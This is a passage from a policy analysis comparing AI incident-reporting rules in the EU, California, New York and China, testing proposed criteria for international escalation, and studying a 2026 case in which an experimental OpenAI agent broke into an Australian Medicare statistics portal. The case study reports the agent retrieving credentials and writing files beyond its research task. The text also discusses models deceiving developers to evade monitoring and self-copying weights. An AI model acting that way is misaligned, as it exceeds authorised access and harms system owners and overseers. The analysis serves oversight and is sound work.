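Under Article 73, the maker of a high-risk system normally reports to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also deals with unsafe products. The maker has at most 15 days to report, or less after a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

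This duty has little to apply to in December 2026. In July, the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a company could reasonably argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to report on.

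The July regulation also puts the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, in sole charge of most products whose maker also built the underlying model. Chatbots from the large developers would generally qualify. The AI Office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine records and demand access to the product. If such a product is high-risk, its maker must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the member state where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. For example, if an American company has its European representative in Ireland and its product fails in a Polish hospital, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority.

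### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" developer and has more duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it would respond to an incident. In an analysis, the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than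 $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The duty matters because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

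- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

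Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule requires a company to notify "an authority" that is appropriate to the incident, such as the police. Summaries of the law are often unclear about this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, for example, describes both deadlines as applying to reports to the emergency office. A company could meet the 24-hour deadline by calling the local sheriff and not tell the state office for two more weeks. The rule also applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a model had escaped and seemed about to disrupt a hospital, but had not deceived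 its developer or hurt anyone, the company might have no duty to report it yet.

The emergency office must review the reports and may send them to the governor, the state legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary, which may help lawmakers but will come too late for anyone responding to an emergency.

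The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Employees may therefore matter more than fines. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the duties in SB 53 are legally binding, so an employee who reports a breach is legally protected against retaliation. The whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident slightly differently from the main definition. It includes the theft of weights that leads only to property damage, so such a theft could count as a critical safety incident for the employee but not for the company.

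### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state policy, predicted that she might request amendments to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Zhang and colleagues describe the final text as nearly identical to SB 53 but stronger in places. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and repeat offenders will face penalties of up to $3 million. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will handle oversight.

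The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A December 2025 executive order treats state AI laws as an obstacle to national policy, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if that rule does not require companies to report to California. The state's emergency managers could then stop receiving the reports they get now.

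The lack of a federal reporting law also weakens the new channel between the US and China, because American officials can warn China only about incidents they know of. A company that told California about an escaped model would have met its duty under SB 53, and the federal government might not find out unless the state or the company chose to tell it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntarily promised, in published policies, to inform the government when a model reaches certain capabilities, but those promises don't cover incidents.

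### China

China already includes AI in its national emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That seems plausible, although listing AI security does not give local officials instructions for dealing with an escaped model.

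China's binding rules deal mostly with other dangers. Since 2023, public-facing AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register. To pass the security assessment, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turns these requirements into checks for 31 risks, including harmful content, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service. A draft from February 2024 had also called for developers to pay attention to models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons.

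The register's strength is that regulators can keep a service off the market by refusing approval. However, it does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and whether it covers a service depends on the service's influence on the public rather than on how much computing went into the model.

In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued advisory guidelines for providers on responding to generative AI security incidents. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and describe what to do in each of the four phases of Chinese emergency management.

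The Cyberspace Administration's general rules on cybersecurity incidents are binding and set much shorter deadlines. They took effect in November 2025 and cover incidents in the top three of four severity levels. Operators of critical infrastructure must report such an incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. An AI agent's attack on a bank could easily fall under these rules, but a model's helping somebody design a pathogen probably would not.

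Several Chinese bodies might respond to an AI emergency, as they did when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers might take over the agent. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent and be ready to shut it down.

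The response was quick, but much of it concerned organisations that the state already controls. It gives little idea of which official would order a private developer to stop a model, or whom a foreign government should call.

### Adding safety policies to the Chinese register

Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators also use the register to prepare for catastrophic risks. To get approval, a developer would have to adopt a frontier safety policy and pass tests for dangerous capabilities.

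The policy would name several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards the developer would add at each one. Developers could use tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe both the thresholds and the safeguards.

If China adopted this proposal, its rules could become stricter than the Western rules that inspired the proposal. A Californian developer has to publish and follow a framework, but no official has to approve the framework before the developer releases a model. A Chinese regulator could refuse to register a model if its developer had a policy with no substance.

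Companies' record on voluntary promises supports making the policies compulsory. Twenty companies agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such commitments into law.

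California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. It requires large developers to have a framework and follow it, but they may rewrite it at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A Chinese rule that required developers to register their policies would also need to require approval for changes, or developers could weaken the policies after registering them.

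Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies also depend on good tests and honest companies, and do little once an emergency has begun. They suggest other measures for responding to an emergency, such as having cloud providers watch for models that are copying themselves and cut off those models' computing power.

### The duties side by side

The table covers the duties most relevant to an emergency agreement. The EU column describes the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, including the voluntary Code. New York's rules start in January 2027.

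| Measure | EU | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Notice within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of knowing that a model will | No register in California, where developers publish a report when they release a model | Registration of public-facing services before release |
| Disclosure | Technical details to the AI Office on request, and public summaries where necessary | Published safety frameworks; California also receives summaries of risks from internal use | Documents on training data and monitoring, and a security assessment |
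| Reporting trigger | Serious incidents involving the model | In California, death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Cybersecurity incidents above the lowest severity |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. New York: 72 hours | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
| Tripwires | Companies define risk tiers and safeguards | Companies set their own thresholds and must follow their frameworks | None required for catastrophic risks |
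| Contingency plan | Companies must maintain and fund a process for handling incidents | Companies describe how they would respond | AI is in the national plan, and a standard asks providers for emergency plans |
| Duty to tell other states | None outside the EU | None, though California may tell the federal government | None in these rules |

### How far the rules are converging

Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global convergence around frontier safety policies. Laws in the EU and the two American states support this view, since all three expect a developer to decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, test for them, prepare safeguards and report serious failures. These laws also drew on policies that the leading companies had written, so a developer that sells in several places can reuse much of its work in each.

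The EU has spelled out the duties in more detail than the companies did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough developers adopt it.

The Chinese government shares many of the EU's and US states' concerns about frontier AI, but does not yet impose the same duties on its developers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, as the Western texts do, but the framework is not binding. Zhang and colleagues accept that China's current regulations mainly target harmful content and security problems.

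Even where the rules use similar words, they may require a developer to do different things. Suppose a model copies its weights to rented servers abroad. The developer finds the copy and has it deleted two days later, before anyone is hurt.

Under the EU's Code, this looks like a case for the five-day deadline, which applies explicitly when a model takes its own weights. But under the Code, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording, and the Act defines a serious incident largely by the harm that results. A company could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

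California's law would not require the company to report the copying as a theft of weights or a loss of control, because both require death or bodily injury. The company would have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues found that most EU and Californian reporting triggers depend on harm. In China, the event might count as a serious cybersecurity incident, which the company would have to report within hours.

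SB 53's computing threshold is also ten times the EU's. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, but the same model is too small to be covered by SB 53. The gap could change, since the Commission can amend its criteria and a Californian agency must recommend updates every year from 2027.

The laws differ most on registration. The EU requires notice to regulators when a large model exists or soon will, even if the public never uses it. China's register lets officials control what the public can use, but a far more capable model inside a laboratory could be left off it. Two governments could therefore both register frontier models and still have no comparable lists to exchange.

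The rules therefore have little in common. A large developer that offers a frontier model to the public in Europe, California and China has to document some of its safety work, plan for incidents, and report at least some serious harms. None of the three requires a specific response when a model crosses a common threshold. An international agreement would have to add such a requirement, a common definition of a reportable near miss, and a duty to warn other states.

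### Reports to an office that cannot act

A report is of limited use if the office that receives it can't act on it. When SB 53 passed, the technology news article *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, published by Maginative, questioned whether the Office of Emergency Services would know what to do with reports of deceptive AI, and whether the attorney general had the technical expertise to enforce the law. The statute gives neither office the power to enter a cloud provider's systems or order a developer to shut down a model.

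Mengesha and colleagues argue that more rules for companies increase the demands on the state, because someone may have to respond to each report or crossed threshold. In their small pilot, mobilising institutions helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only about 4% of them. Containing a deployed AI system was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability they rated. These tentative ratings suggest that an office that can call meetings but can't contain a model would lack the most important capability in some of the worst cases.

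The objection applies less to the EU, where the authority that receives the reports can also take a model off the market. But it has no legal power outside the EU, and even a two-day reporting deadline is slow for a model that is copying itself. Chinese regulators have the most control over what companies release domestically, but they would need foreign help to remove a copy from servers abroad.

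Supporters of reporting can reply that an emergency office can help without controlling the model. California's office already works with police, hospitals and utilities, and could warn them about an attack even if it could not stop the agent behind it. A series of reports may also reveal a shared fault that no company noticed in its own cases, and give legislators evidence for stronger powers. One of SB 53's stated purposes is to inform the authorities of emerging risks, and a report made within 15 days can serve it well.

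These benefits are real for dangers that develop over weeks or months. In a fast emergency, they depend on the report quickly reaching someone who can act, which SB 53 leaves to the discretion of state officials. Under the law, California's emergency office "may" send incident reports to the federal government. Without giving the office any new technical powers, the legislature could require it to send a report immediately when a model has left the developer's control or affected systems abroad. Federal officials would then have a report to pass on to other countries.

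## A test of criteria for international escalation

The laws in the EU, the US states and China specify when companies should report to an authority, but mostly not when that authority should warn other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision and tries them on ten incidents, judging that five warranted escalation. The criteria are a useful first draft, but the paper does not always apply them as written, and three of the ten results might change if it did.

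### The eight criteria

Officials escalate an incident if other states need to act, send an alert if sharing information or expertise would be enough, and otherwise discard it. They answer these questions in order until one of them settles the outcome:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? Officials also record how confident they are. If they are unsure, they keep the case open while they gather evidence.
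2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, but the researchers exclude nothing.
3. Has one of three dangers appeared? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a system that its developer cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down. Any of them means immediate escalation, even if nobody has come to harm yet.
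4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with a recent incident, officials assess the combined harm. "Recent" means within about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has it caused severe harm? Officials rate ten categories of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, on a five-level scale. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category means escalation.
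6. Do states need to cooperate to stop it spreading? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if containing it requires action abroad. If neither is true, officials send an alert.
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others? If so, they escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? Officials send an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

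The third criterion resembles the health regulations' list of diseases that states must always report. Under the seventh, which is more unusual, officials consider whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the model and its data, and whether society can recover. For each, they estimate D, the share of the damage that is permanent, from 0 to 1. Nobody will know D in the first hours, so they start with the highest value that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more. This follows an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open until better information arrives is valuable when damage may be irreversible.

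### Ten incidents

Nearly all the incidents came from the public AI Incident Database. The researchers applied the criteria to each one and noted what evidence would have been available at the time. They then altered some facts to see whether the outcome would change. The reasons in this table follow the study's appendix.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm |
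| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, 2026 | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or emotional dependence, from 2025 | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code, 2026 | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
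| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, 2025 | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza, 2024 | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later attacked a Canadian school, 2026 | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI, 2024–2026 | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
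| A Russian network planted propaganda to contaminate AI training data, from 2024 | Escalate | Severe harm |

Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to make payments. Moltbook secured the database within hours, so the incident warranted an alert under the criteria. It would have warranted escalation if thieves had used the tokens to move money.

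### An espionage campaign and a ricin plot

The espionage case illustrates the criteria most clearly. In September 2025, a group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent did most of the reconnaissance, found weaknesses, wrote attack code and extracted data, while people stepped in at key decisions. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

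AI's role was clear, so the case passed the first two criteria. Anthropic still controlled its model, so the case met none of the conditions for immediate escalation. It also matched no earlier pattern. The researchers escalated the case at the fifth criterion because they rated the harm at level 4. If the hackers had repeated the campaign with other companies' models, the fourth and sixth criteria would have applied too.

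The study also states that this attack "triggered a red line under SB 53". That is doubtful because the law was not yet in force. *California SB 53* (2025) also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack could reach the law's threshold for casualties or damage.

In November 2025, Indian authorities arrested suspects in the ricin plot and seized chemicals for making the poison. The researchers discarded the case at the first criterion because the main suspect was a doctor who already knew some toxicology and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. In a variation where an AI system had helped make the ricin, the third criterion required immediate escalation.

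The outcome therefore depended on evidence that only investigators and the developer might have. The researchers ask whether officials need a "hold for investigation" option when they suspect a weapon of this kind. But their first criterion already requires officials to keep an uncertain case open, so on a strict reading this case should not have been discarded yet.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

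In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado summarise three faults in existing rules, and the full study identifies a fourth. The first is that most rules require a company to report only after someone has confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights, but is unlikely to see what the thief does with them in another country. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain the model.

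The statutes mostly support this criticism. Under SB 53, only dangerous deception by a model is reportable before anyone is harmed. But the study gets some details wrong. It cites the law's whistleblower section for the reporting duty, and at one point uses that section's broader definition, which includes property damage. It also describes a single death as far below SB 53's minimum, but one death is enough if it results from loss of control or stolen weights.

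SB 53 has a partial remedy that the researchers do not discuss. It lets members of the public report incidents too, so a hospital or a victim could supply evidence that the developer lacks. However, the state's emergency office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

EU financial regulation shows that a law can require incident reports before harm is established. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the detailed criteria for a major incident, malicious access to systems that support critical functions should always count as major, even if the firm does not yet know the consequences.

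The study's own example of this fault is less convincing. OpenAI had closed the Canadian attacker's account over violent activity, but judged that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. An earlier warning might have helped, but the study's criteria would not have produced one, because they exclude incidents that AI did not help to cause.

### Judging incidents one at a time

At the peak of the Grok scandal, users were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The researchers estimate that each image alone might rate level 2 or 3, so officials who judged them separately would never escalate. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires them to add such cases together.

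DORA does count smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the tests for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month. The regulation requires both the shared cause and the six-month window, although the study at one point describes them as alternatives.

Suppose a faulty update disrupts a bank's payment service twice in six months. Each failure affects a different 60,000 of the bank's million customers and costs the bank €60,000. Neither failure is major alone under DORA, because the thresholds are 100,000 customers, or 10% of the total, and €100,000. Together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000. That passes two thresholds, which is enough to count as a major incident when a critical service is involved. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and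 significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) contains a similar rule.

The AI Act also covers some patterns. Its definition of a "widespread infringement", which the European Commission quotes in its draft guidance, includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once, if it is "likely to cause harm" to people's collective interests. But the definition requires a breach of the law, and the guidance does not cover general-purpose models.

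Copying DORA's rule would solve only part of the problem, because each bank checks only its own incidents. Three of the four linked incidents in the Russian campaign produced no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. French government analysts, journalists and media auditors found the connections months or years after some of the incidents. The study's 30-, 60- and 90-day windows could have closed by then, and it provides no way to reopen them. An international system would need to accept evidence from outsiders like these and let officials reconsider old cases.

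### Thresholds that nobody can test

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A court can take several months to interpret that phrase, but a duty officer would have to know every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in a company's data. The researchers recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for the phrase beforehand and testing them on real incidents.

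The researchers' own criteria have the same weakness. The sixth also covers whether the affected country can cope, since a lack of capacity would justify an alert. Nobody can judge this reliably during an emergency unless the country has been honest about its capacity beforehand. The researchers propose regular self-assessments, like the 35-indicator assessments under the health regulations.

The severity scale is also "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm, according to the researchers, because its upper levels depend on tangible outcomes. It gives no extra weight to child victims either. The group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but this did not raise the rating.

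### Harm without a beginning or end

The fourth fault concerns ongoing harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Its models are available around the world, so the sixth criterion would always call for escalation. Officials would either send a permanent warning that everyone ignored or stop paying attention to the problem.

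Banks expect a certain level of fraud losses and respond when losses rise above it. The researchers propose similar tolerances for AI, but companies do not yet measure the same things. Anthropic, for instance, looked for conversations that distorted users' view of reality, their values or their actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000. Someone would also have to decide whether the starting level was acceptable, because a tolerance based on current levels could treat half a million vulnerable users a week as normal.

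### How far to trust the test

Five escalations out of ten is not a detection rate, because nobody separately decided which incidents other states needed to hear about, so mistakes cannot be counted. The researchers also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results without independent raters. They deliberately included hard cases, and two of the five escalations overlap because the contaminated training data was part of the wider Russian campaign.

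Other raters might well have disagreed. The researchers discarded the Israeli case because it was military, although the second criterion excludes no domain and they rated the case's severity at level 5. They sent only an alert about the OpenClaw agent because they assumed its developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the underlying model or the person running the agent, so nobody could have confirmed this, and the third criterion arguably required immediate escalation. The study attributes the escalation of the Grok images to severity in one passage and to cross-border spread in another.

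The researchers also relied on public evidence. In the espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected the activity, investigated it and published the findings, and outsiders could not verify its main claims. Officials with access to confidential records might reach a different result, or reach the same one sooner.

For frontier AI emergencies, the largest gap is that the third criterion did not decide any of the ten cases as they actually happened and mattered only in variations of them. The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems would have been a better test, because the result would have depended on whether OpenAI could confirm during the intrusion that it could stop its models.

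### False alarms and missed incidents

The third criterion could also produce many false alarms. Developers cannot shut down downloaded copies of open-weight models, so if the criterion were read literally, an ordinary fraud committed with such a copy would be escalated directly to other governments.

A false alarm may cost the developer business and embarrass its government, and officials abroad waste time on it. The cost of a missed incident falls mainly on the people it harms, who may live in countries that had no say in the decision. Let p be the chance that an incident is a real emergency, F the cost of a false alarm and M the harm that a warning would prevent. Warning other states is worthwhile when:

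p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the harm from silence (M) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (F), a 1% chance that the emergency is real is enough to justify escalating. But a government that bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from silence would wait until the chance was about 9%. These figures are invented, but governments are biased towards silence whenever most of the victims are abroad.

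That does not justify sending every warning. If officials warned others whenever the chance was just above 1%, about 99 in 100 of those borderline warnings would be false, and recipients would soon stop reading them. The researchers recognise this danger, and their alert category helps because it lets a government share information without mobilising anyone. States could also make false alarms less damaging for the sender. Aviation accident investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident and do not assign blame, which the researchers consider essential to getting people to report near misses. DORA also limits the burden on the smallest firms by exempting them from the monthly search for patterns.

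The researchers leave the threshold values adjustable so that governments with different attitudes to risk can use the same criteria. This may make the criteria easier to accept, but two states could apply them correctly and still disagree about whether to send a warning. States would at least need a common threshold for the most dangerous cases. Reasonable suspicion that a frontier model has been stolen, or that nobody can shut a system down, should be enough to send a warning, because a needless phone call does little harm by comparison.

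## An AI agent's breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The breach did little direct harm, but government emails published since then show how a company's warning about an AI agent reached the leaders of another country.

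### From the breach to the apology

The agent ran on an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model. OpenAI says it had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which compiles press reports and company statements. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into a non-public part of the portal. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The model lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

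The table gives dates in Australian time. Many come from emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
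| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach at the UN in New York, where it is still 23 September |
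| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

On these dates, OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. Some reports give 84, because they count from 18 June, the American date.

OpenAI's models had also reached three other Australian bodies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, the day the prime minister told Australians about the Medicare breach. The company said this last case had not met its disclosure thresholds because the data seemed to be public. It has not published those thresholds.

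OpenAI says its models did not access individual records at any of the four bodies. Albanese said more cautiously, in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), that no personal information was "believed" to have been accessed at that stage. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by early October. The cybersecurity publication The Record, cited by Bot Mutiny, found that the portal had allowed guest access since March 2025, so some of what the agent did may have been open to any visitor. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether the incident was a hack.

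### Where the time went

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach for about the first 54 of those days. The company found it only after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, when it reviewed what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs.

OpenAI then waited another 29 days. It says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its first notice, emailed on 10 September, was still inaccurate. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. A short early warning followed by corrections, as the 1986 nuclear convention requires, would have been more useful to Services Australia.

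The last nine days passed after OpenAI had emailed the Australian government. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia's cybersecurity centre works around the clock, but its staff did not see the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started checking the reported vulnerability after the weekend. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that official procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but had not been designed for incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the breach was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

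The government has directed most of its criticism at OpenAI. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September. In its review, the prime minister's department (PM&C) judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, but described the company as constructive since then. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its response (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*). Kwon told the lawmakers that OpenAI would now report incidents immediately (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*).

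### The missing duty to notify

Probably no law in either country obliged OpenAI to warn anyone. Australia's data breach law requires notification only from the organisation that holds the personal information, and only when a breach is likely to cause someone serious harm. OpenAI was the intruder, and as far as anyone knows its agent took no personal information.

Even where that law applies, it does not guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's late notice, reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It reported 117 of these at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

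In the US, nothing OpenAI has published about the Medicare case clearly fits any of the four kinds of incident that California's SB 53 requires developers to report. New York's law had not taken effect, and there was no federal equivalent. OpenAI may still have reported the case to California confidentially.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ministers also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions by agents, which could cover some near misses. Another is to consider making it a criminal offence to fail to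 take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. None of this is law yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date.

The new regulator would also have to deal with companies that train their models abroad. The review recommends encouraging frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, partly because this would give the government more leverage over them. Smaller countries may be unable to attract such investment and would then have to rely on the developer's home government.

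### The eight criteria applied

Gomez, Ball and colleagues tried their escalation criteria on ten incidents, but this was not one of them, so the answers below are not theirs. The answers are based on public evidence, and officials with access to the logs might disagree.

| Criterion | Answer for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause it? | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, since the criteria exclude nothing |
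| 3. Has one of the three gravest dangers appeared? | Probably not. OpenAI has not reported losing the ability to stop the model |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Probably. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems within about a month |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | No. Albanese called the direct effects minor |
| 6. Do states need to cooperate to stop it spreading? | Alone, the breach warrants an alert. Combined with the Hugging Face case, it involves confirmed harm in two countries and warrants escalation |
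| 7. Will permanent damage affect other countries? | There is no sign of any |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Arguably. A similar portal might hold patient records, which would support an alert |

Officials would stop at the sixth criterion. The fourth criterion would determine whether they sent an alert or escalated, because the Medicare breach looks more serious as the second sign of a problem than as an isolated fault. By 12 August OpenAI knew about both intrusions, but the public knew only about the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's article *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*.

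Either result would have meant telling Australia. But the criteria are for officials, who can apply them only to incidents they know about. The published accounts do not mention any American official who knew about the breach before Australia did.

The third criterion, which covers systems a developer may be unable to shut down, also has a gap. In June OpenAI could presumably have stopped the model at any time, but for about 54 days it did not know it had a reason to.

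### What preparation would have changed

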